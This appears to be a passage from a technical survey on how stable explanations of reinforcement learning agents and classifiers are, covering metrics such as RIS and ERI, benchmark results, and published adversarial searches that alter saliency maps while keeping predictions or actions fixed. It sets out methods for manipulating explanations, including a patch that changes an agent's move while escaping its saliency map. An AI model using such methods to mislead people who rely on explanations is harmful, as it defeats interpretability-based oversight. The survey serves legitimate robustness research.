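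Random noise also tends to miss the worst case in high dimensions. If an explanation responds to changes in only one direction of a 6,400-pixel frame, random noise typically moves it about one-eightieth as far as a step of the same length in that direction. Some researchers therefore search for the most damaging perturbation instead.

The scale of the explanation affects both measures. Multiplying every Q-value by ten leaves a greedy agent's play unchanged but makes its gradient map look ten times less stable. Comparing the stability of gradients and Shapley values has the same problem, because the two methods produce numbers of different sizes.

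### Relative input stability

Agarwal and colleagues proposed relative input stability (RIS) to make different explanation methods comparable. It uses percentage changes:

$$\text{RIS}(s)=\max_{s'\in N(s)}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(s)-e(s')}{e(s)}\right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{s-s'}{s}\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator above zero. As with the other measures, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

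Suppose a state changes from (1, 2) to (1.01, 2.02) and its attribution changes from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.15). Each input feature changes by 1 per cent, so with the Euclidean norm the denominator is $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}\approx0.0141$. The attributions change by 10 and 50 per cent, so the numerator is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}\approx0.510$. RIS is $0.510/0.0141\approx36$.

Now suppose the second attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.051 instead. It moves by the same 0.05, but that is a change of 5,000 per cent, and RIS becomes about 3,536. The other measures hardly react:

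| Measure | Second attribution 0.1 → 0.15 | Second attribution 0.001 → 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Local Lipschitz | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| RIS | 36 | 3,536 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Order of the two features | same | same |

A single feature that barely matters can therefore determine the whole score. The score also depends on which state comes first. If we start from the noisy state and go back to the original, the second attribution falls from 0.051 to 0.001, a drop of 98 per cent, and RIS is only about 70.

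RIS can even reverse a ranking. In the sine example from the previous section, a move from (1, 0.0314) to (1, 0.0157) changes the gradient from (0.1, −1) to (0.1, 0). Integrated gradients keep feature 1 at 0.1 and raise feature 2 from 0.000016 to 0.01. For this one pair of states, the scores are:

| Method | Local Lipschitz | RIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | about 1,250 |

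The gradient is a hundred times less stable than integrated gradients under the local Lipschitz measure, but about six hundred times more stable under RIS, even though the most important feature changed in the gradient map and stayed the same in the integrated gradients.

Near-zero attributions are common. Shapley values measure a feature's contribution relative to an average, so in a linear model any feature close to its average gets an attribution close to zero. Integrated gradients give exactly zero to every pixel that matches the baseline, and the formula then divides by zero, since $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps only the denominator from being zero. A state feature that is exactly zero also causes a division by zero, so any implementation needs a rule for handling zeros, which can affect the score.

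Linear networks provide reference values for RIS. In a linear network with weights $w_i$, the gradient is constant, so its RIS is 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal $w_is_i$, so each attribution changes by the same percentage as its feature and RIS is 1, regardless of the noise. Any constant explanation gets the best possible score, 0, on RIS, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz measure.

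### Dividing by the change in the network

Agarwal and colleagues' two alternatives to dividing by the change in the input keep the numerator of RIS. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the percentage change in the activations $z$ of a hidden layer, and relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in the network's raw scores $h$:

$$\text{RRS: }\ \max\left(\left\lVert\frac{z(s)-z(s')}{z(s)}\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)\qquad\text{ROS: }\ \max\bigl(\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)$$

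RRS requires access to the network's internals, while ROS needs only its outputs. RRS has its own problem with zeros, because ReLU units often output exactly zero.

The denominator of ROS is an absolute change in the agent's outputs, which are in units of reward, so ROS depends on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the optimal Q-values by ten and leaves the best policy unchanged, but it reduces the ROS of a gradient map to a tenth. Noise that shifts all the Q-values together also enlarges the denominator without affecting the choice of action. Using the change in the action margin as the denominator would remove this second problem.

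The three measures are mathematically linked. For a neural network classifier, Agarwal and colleagues prove that RIS is at most a constant times $L_1$ times RRS, where $L_1$ bounds how strongly the hidden layer can react to the input. In their experiments, this upper limit on RIS was on average 233 per cent above the measured value.

They tested six attribution methods and the random control on data about credit risk, bail decisions and income. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best on RRS and ROS, by 12.7 per cent on average. The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every method, but this is because the metrics have different denominators, and it doesn't show that the explanations are more stable in one sense than another.

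*There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of image networks called vision transformers, also objects that the local Lipschitz measure penalises correct explanations of unstable models. It therefore adds Xu-Darme and colleagues' Local Surrogate Stability, which uses the saliency map to build a linear approximation of the model's output near the original input. The score thus accounts for how the output behaves there.

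### Comparing orders and pictures

Often a user cares only about which features come first. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each attribution with its position in the ranking and correlates the positions. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of features. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *MCIR* (2026) reports $1-\tau_b$ as a measure of instability, where $\tau_b$ is a version of $\tau$ that allows for ties. The result lies between 0 and 2, and the same work uses half that value for another purpose, so readers need to check which scale a given number is on.

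*MCIR* uses the measure in a test that adds up to 32 noisy near-copies of one feature to the data and records how much the ranking of the original features changes. The correlation between the feature and its copies is about 0.98 to 0.995. The test suits agents well because their states can already contain such near-copies. An Atari agent's state, for example, stacks the last few frames, and most pixels hardly change from one frame to the next. An explanation method might divide a pixel's importance among the frames arbitrarily, and a little noise could change the division.

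Rank correlation treats all features alike, so in a saliency map with thousands of background pixels near zero, rank swaps among those pixels can lower the correlation even if the highlighted region stays the same. Top-k overlap avoids this by counting how many of the $k$ highest-ranked features are the same before and after the perturbation. However, it only counts exact position matches, so if a thin highlighted outline moves by one pixel, the overlap can drop close to zero even though the map would look the same to a person.

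The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical windows score 1, and the overall index is the average over all windows. This average can be misleading for sparse maps. If the highlight on the Pong ball fills 3 per cent of the windows and jumps to the other side of the screen, 94 per cent of the windows are blank in both maps and score 1, so the index stays around 0.94.

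Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two attribution maps, can be misleadingly high when the maps have no negative values. Two unrelated maps whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If the pixels vary by 10 per cent around a common level, the similarity of two unrelated maps is about 0.99.

### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest comparison of explanation stability on trained agents. One of its six environments is Dunk City Dynasty, an online basketball game from NetEase, where the researchers work. Each state in the game consists of 520 numbers about six players and the match. Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Flappy Bird have states of 8, 4 and 12 numbers. In Break Out and Pong, the state is an image shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels in three channels. An actor-critic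 agent played the basketball game, and DQN agents played the rest.

They tested seven explanation methods. Four of them are integrated gradients, SARFA, LIME and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which the benchmark calls perturbation saliency. The other three approximate Shapley values. DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through the network, and GradientSHAP averages gradients between the state and randomly drawn baselines. TabularSHAP, their own method, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. TabularSHAP and LIME were not among the methods for images. The RIS scores were:

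| Environment | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | SARFA | Perturbation saliency | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 1.023 | 1.261 | 1.419 | 1.465 | 1.071 | 1.357 | 1.901 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.646 | 2.623 | 3.134 | 2.800 | 6.408 | 4.878 | 2.871 |
| Cart Pole | 30.734 | 21.104 | 18.520 | 13.713 | 54.193 | 54.694 | 34.063 |
| Flappy Bird | 11.403 | 7.355 | 10.732 | 10.339 | 10.419 | 11.940 | 14.691 |
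| Break Out | – | 0.375 | 0.659 | 0.109 | 0.653 | 0.649 | – |
| Pong | – | 0.044 | 5.490 | 0.758 | 2.291 | 3.570 | – |

For the four environments without images, Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is the most stable method, followed by integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. They call the stability of the perturbation-based methods unsatisfactory and attribute the leading methods' success to their use of gradients.

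The scores only partly support this. DeepSHAP has the lowest RIS in three of the six environments, but integrated gradients has the lowest in Cart Pole and Break Out, and TabularSHAP has the lowest in Dunk City Dynasty, by far the largest of the non-image environments. SARFA, a perturbation method, comes second in Dunk City Dynasty, ahead of all three gradient-based methods, but in Cart Pole it scores 54.2, against 13.7 for integrated gradients. GradientSHAP has the worst score in both image games, and its score in Pong is 125 times that of DeepSHAP. Its random baselines may account for some of this, since they add sampling noise to every explanation.

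The order of the methods also depends on how the results from different environments are combined. Averaging each method's rank over the four non-image environments puts DeepSHAP first, with integrated gradients and TabularSHAP tied for second and GradientSHAP fourth. Averaging the RIS scores themselves puts integrated gradients first and TabularSHAP fourth, because Cart Pole has the largest scores and dominates the average. The table has no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the gap between DeepSHAP's 2.623 and TabularSHAP's 2.646 in Lunar Lander is more than noise.

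TabularSHAP's stability scores need separate treatment because the method explains trees that imitate the agent. A tree's output changes only when the input crosses one of its thresholds, so small noise often changes nothing. In states where the trees imitate the agent poorly, the explanation can be stable but wrong about the agent.

The printed RIS formula matches that of Agarwal and colleagues, except that it omits the condition that the prediction stay the same. (The benchmark paper also credits RIS to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed the local Lipschitz measure.) Subhash and colleagues also omit the condition from their formula, but they state in the text that they consider only cases where the model is robust to the disturbance. If the benchmark's code follows the printed formula, some of its scores come from comparing explanations of states in which the agent acts differently.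 An explanation should change when the action does, but that change raises RIS. Because RIS takes a maximum, a single perturbed copy that changes the action can set the score for a state.

This would matter most where the action margin is small. A Cart Pole agent balances the pole by switching between left and right pushes, so it probably spends much of its time close to a switch, which may partly explain the high scores in that game. The omission would also unfairly penalize methods such as SARFA more than methods that ignore the choice of action, because SARFA's maps depend on how the chosen action compares with the others.

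The benchmark also shows that an explanation method can score well on faithfulness and poorly on stability when applied to real agents. To measure faithfulness, Xiong and colleagues added noise to the features that each explanation ranked highest, then separately to those it ranked lowest, and recorded how much the network's output changed. If an explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot in the first case and little in the second. In Dunk City Dynasty, LIME had the best scores in both cases, 0.954 and 0.274, and the next best score for the lowest-ranked features was 0.662. LIME also had the worst RIS in that game.

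Computing time limits how many states such a test can cover. GradientSHAP and LIME took about 10 seconds per explanation in Dunk City Dynasty, so explaining 100 states and 50 copies of each would take about 14 hours. TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, so the same test would take about 15 seconds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that testing integrated gradients on 100 images, with 50 copies of each and 200 integration steps, requires a million passes through the network. It proposes estimating the visual noise in a single map as a faster substitute, but advises using this alongside tests of faithfulness. The substitute can also miss instability, because each map can look smooth even when the highlighted area jumps from the ball to the score display between two states.

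### Measurements in robotics, driving and industrial control

Outside games, researchers have rarely measured how stable an agent's explanations are. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to the procedure above. It studies vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions and usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. The researchers added strong Gaussian noise to parts of the image that don't matter for the task, then reported the cosine similarity of the saliency maps and the mean squared change in the action. The second measure is useful because a robot's movements are continuous and almost never stay exactly the same.

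| Saliency method | Cosine similarity of maps | Mean squared change in action |
|---|---|---|
| ISS (their own) | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Attention | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

Token-norm maps were the most stable, although the action changed most in that test. The maps could be insensitive, or they could be nearly flat, in which case the cosine similarity would be close to 1 whatever the pattern. The three tests also may not be comparable. The choice of saliency map can't affect what the robot does, so if all three tests used the same policy and images, the noise must have differed.

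The researchers also tested whether maps change when actions do. They moved, covered or retextured parts of the image and correlated the change in the map with the change in the action. For ISS, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for geometric, patch and texture changes. A map that never changes would get a perfect cosine in the first test but fail this one, because it can't correlate with anything.

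*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) compares driving networks modelled on two kinds of biological synapse. It uses SSIM to measure how similar each network's saliency maps are with and without Gaussian noise, and treats this stability as a property of the network, like its prediction error and crash rate. The study also estimates a Lipschitz constant for each network's predictions over a drive, as a measure of how smoothly it steers. Readers can use the two measures to check whether unstable maps accompany unstable driving.

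Some work on agents uses "stability" to mean the robustness of the policy rather than of the explanation. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents with the help of Shapley values, tests "stability" by measuring the rewards the agent collects on a pendulum task when the state is noisy. The agent performed well under noise and did much worse without the learned Shapley values, but the test doesn't show whether noise changes the values themselves.

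*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines input perturbations, gradients and Shapley values to examine an agent that controls an industrial compressed air system. It averages the Shapley values over many states, plots how a feature's attribution varies with its value, and breaks down single decisions. The plots can help reveal instability. If the pressure is almost the same in two states but its attribution is very different, either the other features explain the difference or the attribution is unstable.

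### Two proposals from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, replace the maximum with an average and put the result on a fixed scale. If $d$ is some distance between explanations and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise, their Explanation Reliability Index for noisy inputs is

$$\text{ERI-S}(s)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(s)},\qquad \Delta(s)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[d(e(s),\,e(s+\delta))\bigr]$$

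A value near 1 means that the explanation hardly changes under typical noise. Occasional outliers affect the score less than they affect RIS, and the formula doesn't divide by attributions. But if $d$ is an ordinary distance, scores aren't comparable across methods, even though the scale is fixed. An explanation with an average change of 0.1 scores 0.91, and the same explanation multiplied by ten scores 0.5. The definition also doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, so a researcher working with agents would have to add that condition.

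A second version, ERI-T, compares explanations at neighbouring moments in a sequence of $T$ inputs:

$$\text{ERI-T}=\frac{1}{1+\bar d}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $T-1$ distances between one explanation and the next.

For agents, this approach has the advantage of using states that occur in play, so no one has to decide what counts as realistic noise. However, a good explanation sometimes has to change suddenly between frames, for instance when the ball bounces off the paddle and the agent's task changes. Sengupta and colleagues accept that explanations should change abruptly when the underlying system does. One could adapt ERI-T to agents by including only neighbouring states in which the agent takes the same action with a similar margin.

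They tested the index on classifiers and on forecasts of Norwegian electricity demand, but not on reinforcement learning agents. The ranking of explanation methods barely changed when they used a different distance measure, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. The constant explanation scored a perfect 1 on ERI-T, but a linear model trained on the features it selected had no predictive power, with an $R^2$ of −0.0002 (1 would be perfect prediction). Gradient times input, a simple attribution method, scored only 0.21 on ERI-T, yet its features gave an $R^2$ of 0.87. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient, though the result for gradient times input casts some doubt on "necessary".

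Some of the published figures are hard to interpret. One average change is −0.29, although the definition rules out negative values. On recordings of brain activity, random attributions changed by an average of only 0.004 between neighbouring moments, less than the 0.024 for integrated gradients. The random attributions therefore have an ERI-T of 0.996, although they contain no information. Under input noise, the same random attributions changed by 7.07 on average. Until someone explains this difference, a high ERI-T is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

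The second proposal deals with explanation methods that give different results for the same input. This matters for LIME and for Shapley values, which, as *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, researchers generally have to approximate when there are many features. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run the method many times on one unchanged input and estimate a probability distribution for each feature's attribution. They then measure how little two distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap:

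$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k is the largest number for which every pair among its top $k$ features has a distance of at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. A user then knows how far down the ranking to trust the order.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the distance is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z=\Delta/2\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two Shapley values in the previous section's example were 0.05 and 0.04, each estimated from 100 random orders with a standard error of 0.02. Here $z$ is 0.25 and the distance is about 0.33, far below 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would require a standard error below about 0.0037, which takes roughly 2,850 random orders.

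Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the classifier, the Shapley method was at least as stable as LIME on 96 per cent of the inputs in a dataset about mobile phones, while LIME was at least as stable as the Shapley method on 16 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because of ties.) On a heart disease dataset the gap was smaller, at 74 and 36 per cent. On the other two datasets, the Shapley estimates were practically the same on every run and were more stable than LIME's on every input.

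The measure doesn't perturb the input, so it can't replace the noise test, but for an agent it makes sense to run the measure first. If the top features change rank between runs on the same state, a high RIS may mostly reflect the sampling rather than the noise in the state. A plain gradient gives the same result every time, so it gets the best possible score unless two features tie. Any method that assigns each feature a fixed, distinct number regardless of the model also gets the best score, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish such a method from a faithful one.

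## Searching for the worst small change to the state

Random noise rarely finds the change that disturbs an explanation most, and drawing more noisy copies hardly helps. If an explanation of a 6,400-pixel frame responds to a single pattern in which every pixel has equal weight, the most disruptive of 50 noisy copies typically changes the explanation about 3 per cent as much as the worst case would, and the most disruptive of a million about 6 per cent as much.

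An explanation can therefore look stable on 50 noisy copies and still be very unstable. Researchers test for this by searching for the worst perturbation, with the same methods that attackers use to make classifiers mislabel pictures.

### How the search works

For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ d\bigl(e(s+\delta,a,\theta),\,e(s,a,\theta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \pi(s+\delta)=a$$

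Here $d$ is a distance between explanations and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. The usual method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the state.
2. Compute how the distance $d$ would respond to a slight change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that increases $d$.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ or left the valid range of brightness.
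5. Repeat, and keep the perturbed state with the largest $d$ among those in which the agent still takes action $a$.

The random start matters because $d$ has its minimum, zero, at the original state. If $d$ is a squared distance, its gradient is also zero there, so it gives the search no direction.

If the action margin is small, most states on the search path may fail the condition in the last step. A researcher can then subtract from $d$ a penalty that grows as the margin approaches zero, to keep the search among states where the agent takes the same action.

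The second step fails for gradient explanations of ReLU networks because it needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the search has no gradient to follow.

The remedy is to replace each ReLU with the smooth version from the curvature argument above during the search, then test the perturbed state on the original network. The smooth version has to be a compromise, because if it follows the ReLU too closely, nearly all its curvature lies right at the kinks and the search gets stuck again. Occlusion and blur maps don't need this replacement, because they measure differences between outputs, and how those differences change with the input depends only on first derivatives.

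### The first attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced the search in 2017. They used SqueezeNet, a pretrained classifier, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. They rescaled every map to sum to 1, so an attack could succeed only by changing the relative importance of pixels. Each search took 300 steps of half a brightness unit. At the largest permitted change of 8 units, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, which leaves many more steps for adjusting the perturbation.

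They tried three versions of $d$. A top-k attack lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest. A mass-centre attack moves the map's centre (the average pixel position weighted by importance) as far as possible. A targeted attack raises the importance of a region the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labelled the picture correctly.

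As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel up or down by 8 units at random. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced this overlap much further. None of the attacks changed the predicted label, and the network's confidence stayed about the same.

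How badly random noise underestimates instability depends on the distance measure. In the baseline, random noise seems damaging enough when measured by top-1,000 overlap, but this measure counts exact positions, and the noise mostly rearranged small pockets of the map while its overall shape stayed much the same. The mass-centre attack moved the map's centre the furthest, and the researchers found that this distance agreed best with what people see.

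Maps of the small CIFAR-10 photographs were harder to disturb than maps of ImageNet photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of pixels, which gives an attacker fewer small changes to add up. But the networks also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

The attack also worked on influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training examples that contributed most to it. In tests on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential examples were still in the top five after a perturbation of 8 units. Across all the training pictures, the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas the rank correlation was still 0.8 after random noise of about 10 units.

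Dombrowski and colleagues went further in 2019 by making the explanation match a map chosen in advance. For an image $x$ with network outputs $g(x)$ and a target map $e^*$, they searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert e(x')-e^*\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term is stricter than requiring an unchanged label, because it covers the probabilities of all the classes. The equivalent for an agent would be to hold every action score nearly constant, which would also stop the search from moving the agent to a point where it almost chooses a different action.

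They tested six explanation methods on the VGG-16 network, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each method. The methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and three that pass relevance backwards under modified rules. For each photograph, the target was the explanation of a second randomly chosen photograph. After a few thousand steps, a dog picture with barely visible changes had an explanation closely resembling that of a cat picture. No classifications changed, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. They got similar results on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

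In another example, the heat map spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it. Checking whether a saliency map looks sensible doesn't protect against such an attack, since the attacker could also choose a target map that looks sensible.

### What later work on classifiers added

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so attacks on text classifiers need another way to limit the perturbation. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) adapts the local Lipschitz measure to account for both how noticeable a change is to a reader and how far it moves the attribution. A similar problem arises when a state combines different kinds of quantities, as in Lunar Lander, because a single $\epsilon$ for all the features makes little sense.

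A search can show that an explanation is unstable by finding a large change in it, but failing to find one does not show that the explanation is stable, because the search may have been too weak. This is a practical concern because searches take a lot of computation. Ghorbani and colleagues evaluated integrated gradients at 100 points along the path, so 300 search steps required 30,000 gradient evaluations for one picture, not counting the computation needed to differentiate them again.

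*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) approaches the problem from the other side and seeks a limit that no permitted perturbation can exceed. It points out that the usual defences, which train the network against attacks of this kind, give no such guarantee. (*FAR* (2020) sets out a general framework for this training.)

The plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network can change only by a limited amount, though the limit may be high. The network has a finite number of linear pieces and therefore a finite number of possible gradients, so no change can exceed the largest difference between two of them. Some summaries overstate what the attacks showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the two founding studies constructed perturbations that can change a ReLU network's attribution by an arbitrarily large amount, which can't be true of the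 plain gradient.

Whether the worst case matters depends on who or what could produce it. *Robust Explainability* (2021) includes both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks in the robustness of attributions. Sensor noise is very unlikely to change thousands of pixels in the worst direction at once, so for a robot with an ordinary camera, the random test is closer to what users will experience. The worst case matters more if investigators rely on saliency maps after an accident and someone with access to the camera images has a reason to mislead them.

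### What an agent adds

Researchers already had methods for attacking an agent's observations. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports such attacks on agents trained with three algorithms, including DQN, in four Atari games. In one example, a small perturbation made an agent miss the ball and lose the point. These attacks aimed to change the agent's behaviour, so an attack on the explanation needs a different objective: to change the explanation while keeping the action fixed.

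In the usual setting, which *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states formally, the attacker may replace the observed state at every time step with another state within $\epsilon$ of it. The game itself continues from the true state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) writes the next state as a draw from

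$$P\bigl(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\ \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is the state that the agent observes. The perturbation reaches the game only through the agent's action. If a greedy agent without memory takes the same action at every step as it would have taken on the true state, the game runs exactly as it would have done without the attacker. The search can then treat each frame separately, as it would treat pictures for a classifier.

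The condition has to hold at every step, though. If the search preserves the action in 99 per cent of steps, a game of 1,000 steps still contains about ten altered actions. After the first, the agent may be in states it would not otherwise have reached. A researcher who lets the agent play on should therefore compare the explanation of each perturbed frame with the explanation of the same frame unperturbed, rather than with that of the frame at the same step of an undisturbed game.

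Memory makes the condition harder to check. The actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues have a memory layer, so a perturbed frame also affects what the agent stores. The agent may take the same action now but a different one five frames later because the perturbation is still affecting its memory. For such an agent, the condition must cover later steps too.

For robots and other agents with continuous actions, the equality has to become a tolerance $\tau$:

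$$\lVert\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\rVert\le\tau$$

The right size of $\tau$ depends on the task. If an arm moves 1 centimetre per second too fast in one direction for ten seconds, it ends up 10 centimetres from where it should be, unless the policy corrects the error. In an unstable system, errors can grow on their own. An error that grows by 5 per cent per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. A sensible way to choose $\tau$ is to check how much reward the agent loses when its actions vary by that amount.

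### Published attacks on explanations of agents

No published study seems to have run this search on a reinforcement learning policy while holding each action fixed. Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, which they describe as the first work on attacks against explanations of deep reinforcement learning. Their attack on the state preserves the total reward but requires the action to change.

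They trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and searched for a single patch that would work on every frame. The patch was meant to change the agent's action while receiving little importance in the patched frame's saliency map. To keep the total reward high, they applied the patch only in the 10 per cent of steps where Q-values varied least across actions, since a wrong move there does little harm. Rewards stayed close to those of the unattacked agents. When they chose the steps where Q-values varied most, rewards fell much further.

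In the Pong example, a patch in the top left corner makes the agent move up instead of down, but the saliency map highlights other parts of the screen. Huai and colleagues conclude that the attack has made the explanation misleading, because the patch is the real reason for the move. The action has changed, so according to the two-by-two table in the first section, the explanation should change too, and it should point to the patch.

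The gradient map may nevertheless be correct about what it measures. It records how the output responds to slight further changes in the patched frame, and the search chose a patch for which that response is small. Removing the patch altogether would still restore the original move. An occlusion map might therefore have exposed it, but Huai and colleagues ran their experiments with two kinds of gradient map. They also give no figures for how often the patch escaped notice, only the illustration from Pong. (Their second attack, which alters the agent's weights, is a separate matter.)

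Other work combines explanations and attacks without testing whether the explanation is stable. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) trains policies to have clearer saliency maps, then attacks the policies in four ways to see whether their behaviour has become more robust. Cheng and colleagues review studies that use explanations to guide attacks. One study perturbed the features that a saliency map marked as important to a team of agents, and another used explanations to pick the critical moments of a game.

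### Saliency maps under attack in ARB4WM

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent measurements. It benchmarks attacks on four Dreamer-family agents, which control simulated robots from images on 20 tasks. Each agent learns a model of its environment, called a world model, and improves its policy using the outcomes the model predicts.

Five attacks use projected gradients or a single gradient step to shift an agent's action probabilities, make its actions more random, lower its estimate of the state's value, displace its internal state, or make that internal state inconsistent with the world model's prediction. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent R2-Dreamer scored 0.819 out of a possible 1 under random noise and between 0.350 and 0.421 under the five attacks, averaged over perturbation sizes. These scores measure the robustness of the policy rather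 than of explanations, but they show how far testing with random noise can understate the damage that perturbations do to a trained agent.

The benchmark also shows that errors persist after an attack stops. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.678 when the value attack covered the first half of each episode and 0.737 when it covered the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to errors stored in the agent's memory. An early attack could also lower the score by leaving the robot in a bad position.

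For the saliency maps, they took the 20th frame of a run of Reacher Easy, a task in which a jointed arm has to reach a target. They covered one patch of the 64 × 64 image at a time and recorded how much the agent's mean action changed. They did this for the original frame and for frames attacked with $\epsilon=0.06$. With $S(i,j)$ as the saliency of a pixel, rescaled to sum to 1, and $c$ as the centre of the target, two of their measures are

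$$\text{centre distance}=\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)\,(i,j)-c\Bigr\rVert,\qquad \text{entropy}=-\sum_{i,j}S(i,j)\log S(i,j)$$

A larger centre distance means that the map's centre lies further from the target, and a higher entropy means that the map is more spread out. The third measure is the share of saliency that falls on the target. The attacked values are averages over the five attacks:

| Agent | Centre distance, original → attacked | Entropy, original → attacked | Share on target, original → attacked |
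|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 12.23 → 14.14 | 0.980 → 0.981 | 3.0% → 1.8% |
| Dreamer | 15.31 → 14.30 | 0.979 → 0.978 | 3.4% → 2.1% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 14.63 → 13.36 | 0.982 → 0.987 | 3.5% → 2.5% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 10.86 → 13.73 | 0.986 → 0.989 | 3.7% → 2.8% |

The centre moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. The attack on consistency with the world model increased the average distance across agents most, by 0.94, and the attack on action probabilities increased it least, by 0.26. Changes in average entropy ranged from −0.0042 to +0.0062, depending on the attack. Only the share on the target changed in the same direction for all four agents, falling by between 24 and 40 per cent.

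The first two measures are poor at detecting instability. Centre distance compares the map with the target, not with the original map, so a map whose centre jumped from one side of the target to the other could keep the same score. Judging by their entropy, the maps also seem to have been almost flat to begin with. With natural logarithms, the printed formula can reach 8.3 for an image of this size, so Zhang and colleagues presumably divided by that maximum. An entropy of 0.98 would then match a map spread evenly over about 85 per cent of the image. The centre of such a map lies near the middle of the image almost regardless of what the policy relies on.

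The saliency results cover one frame and have no control, so they can't show whether random noise of the same size would have changed the maps as much. Zhang and colleagues call these results complementary evidence and treat task scores as their main measure of robustness.

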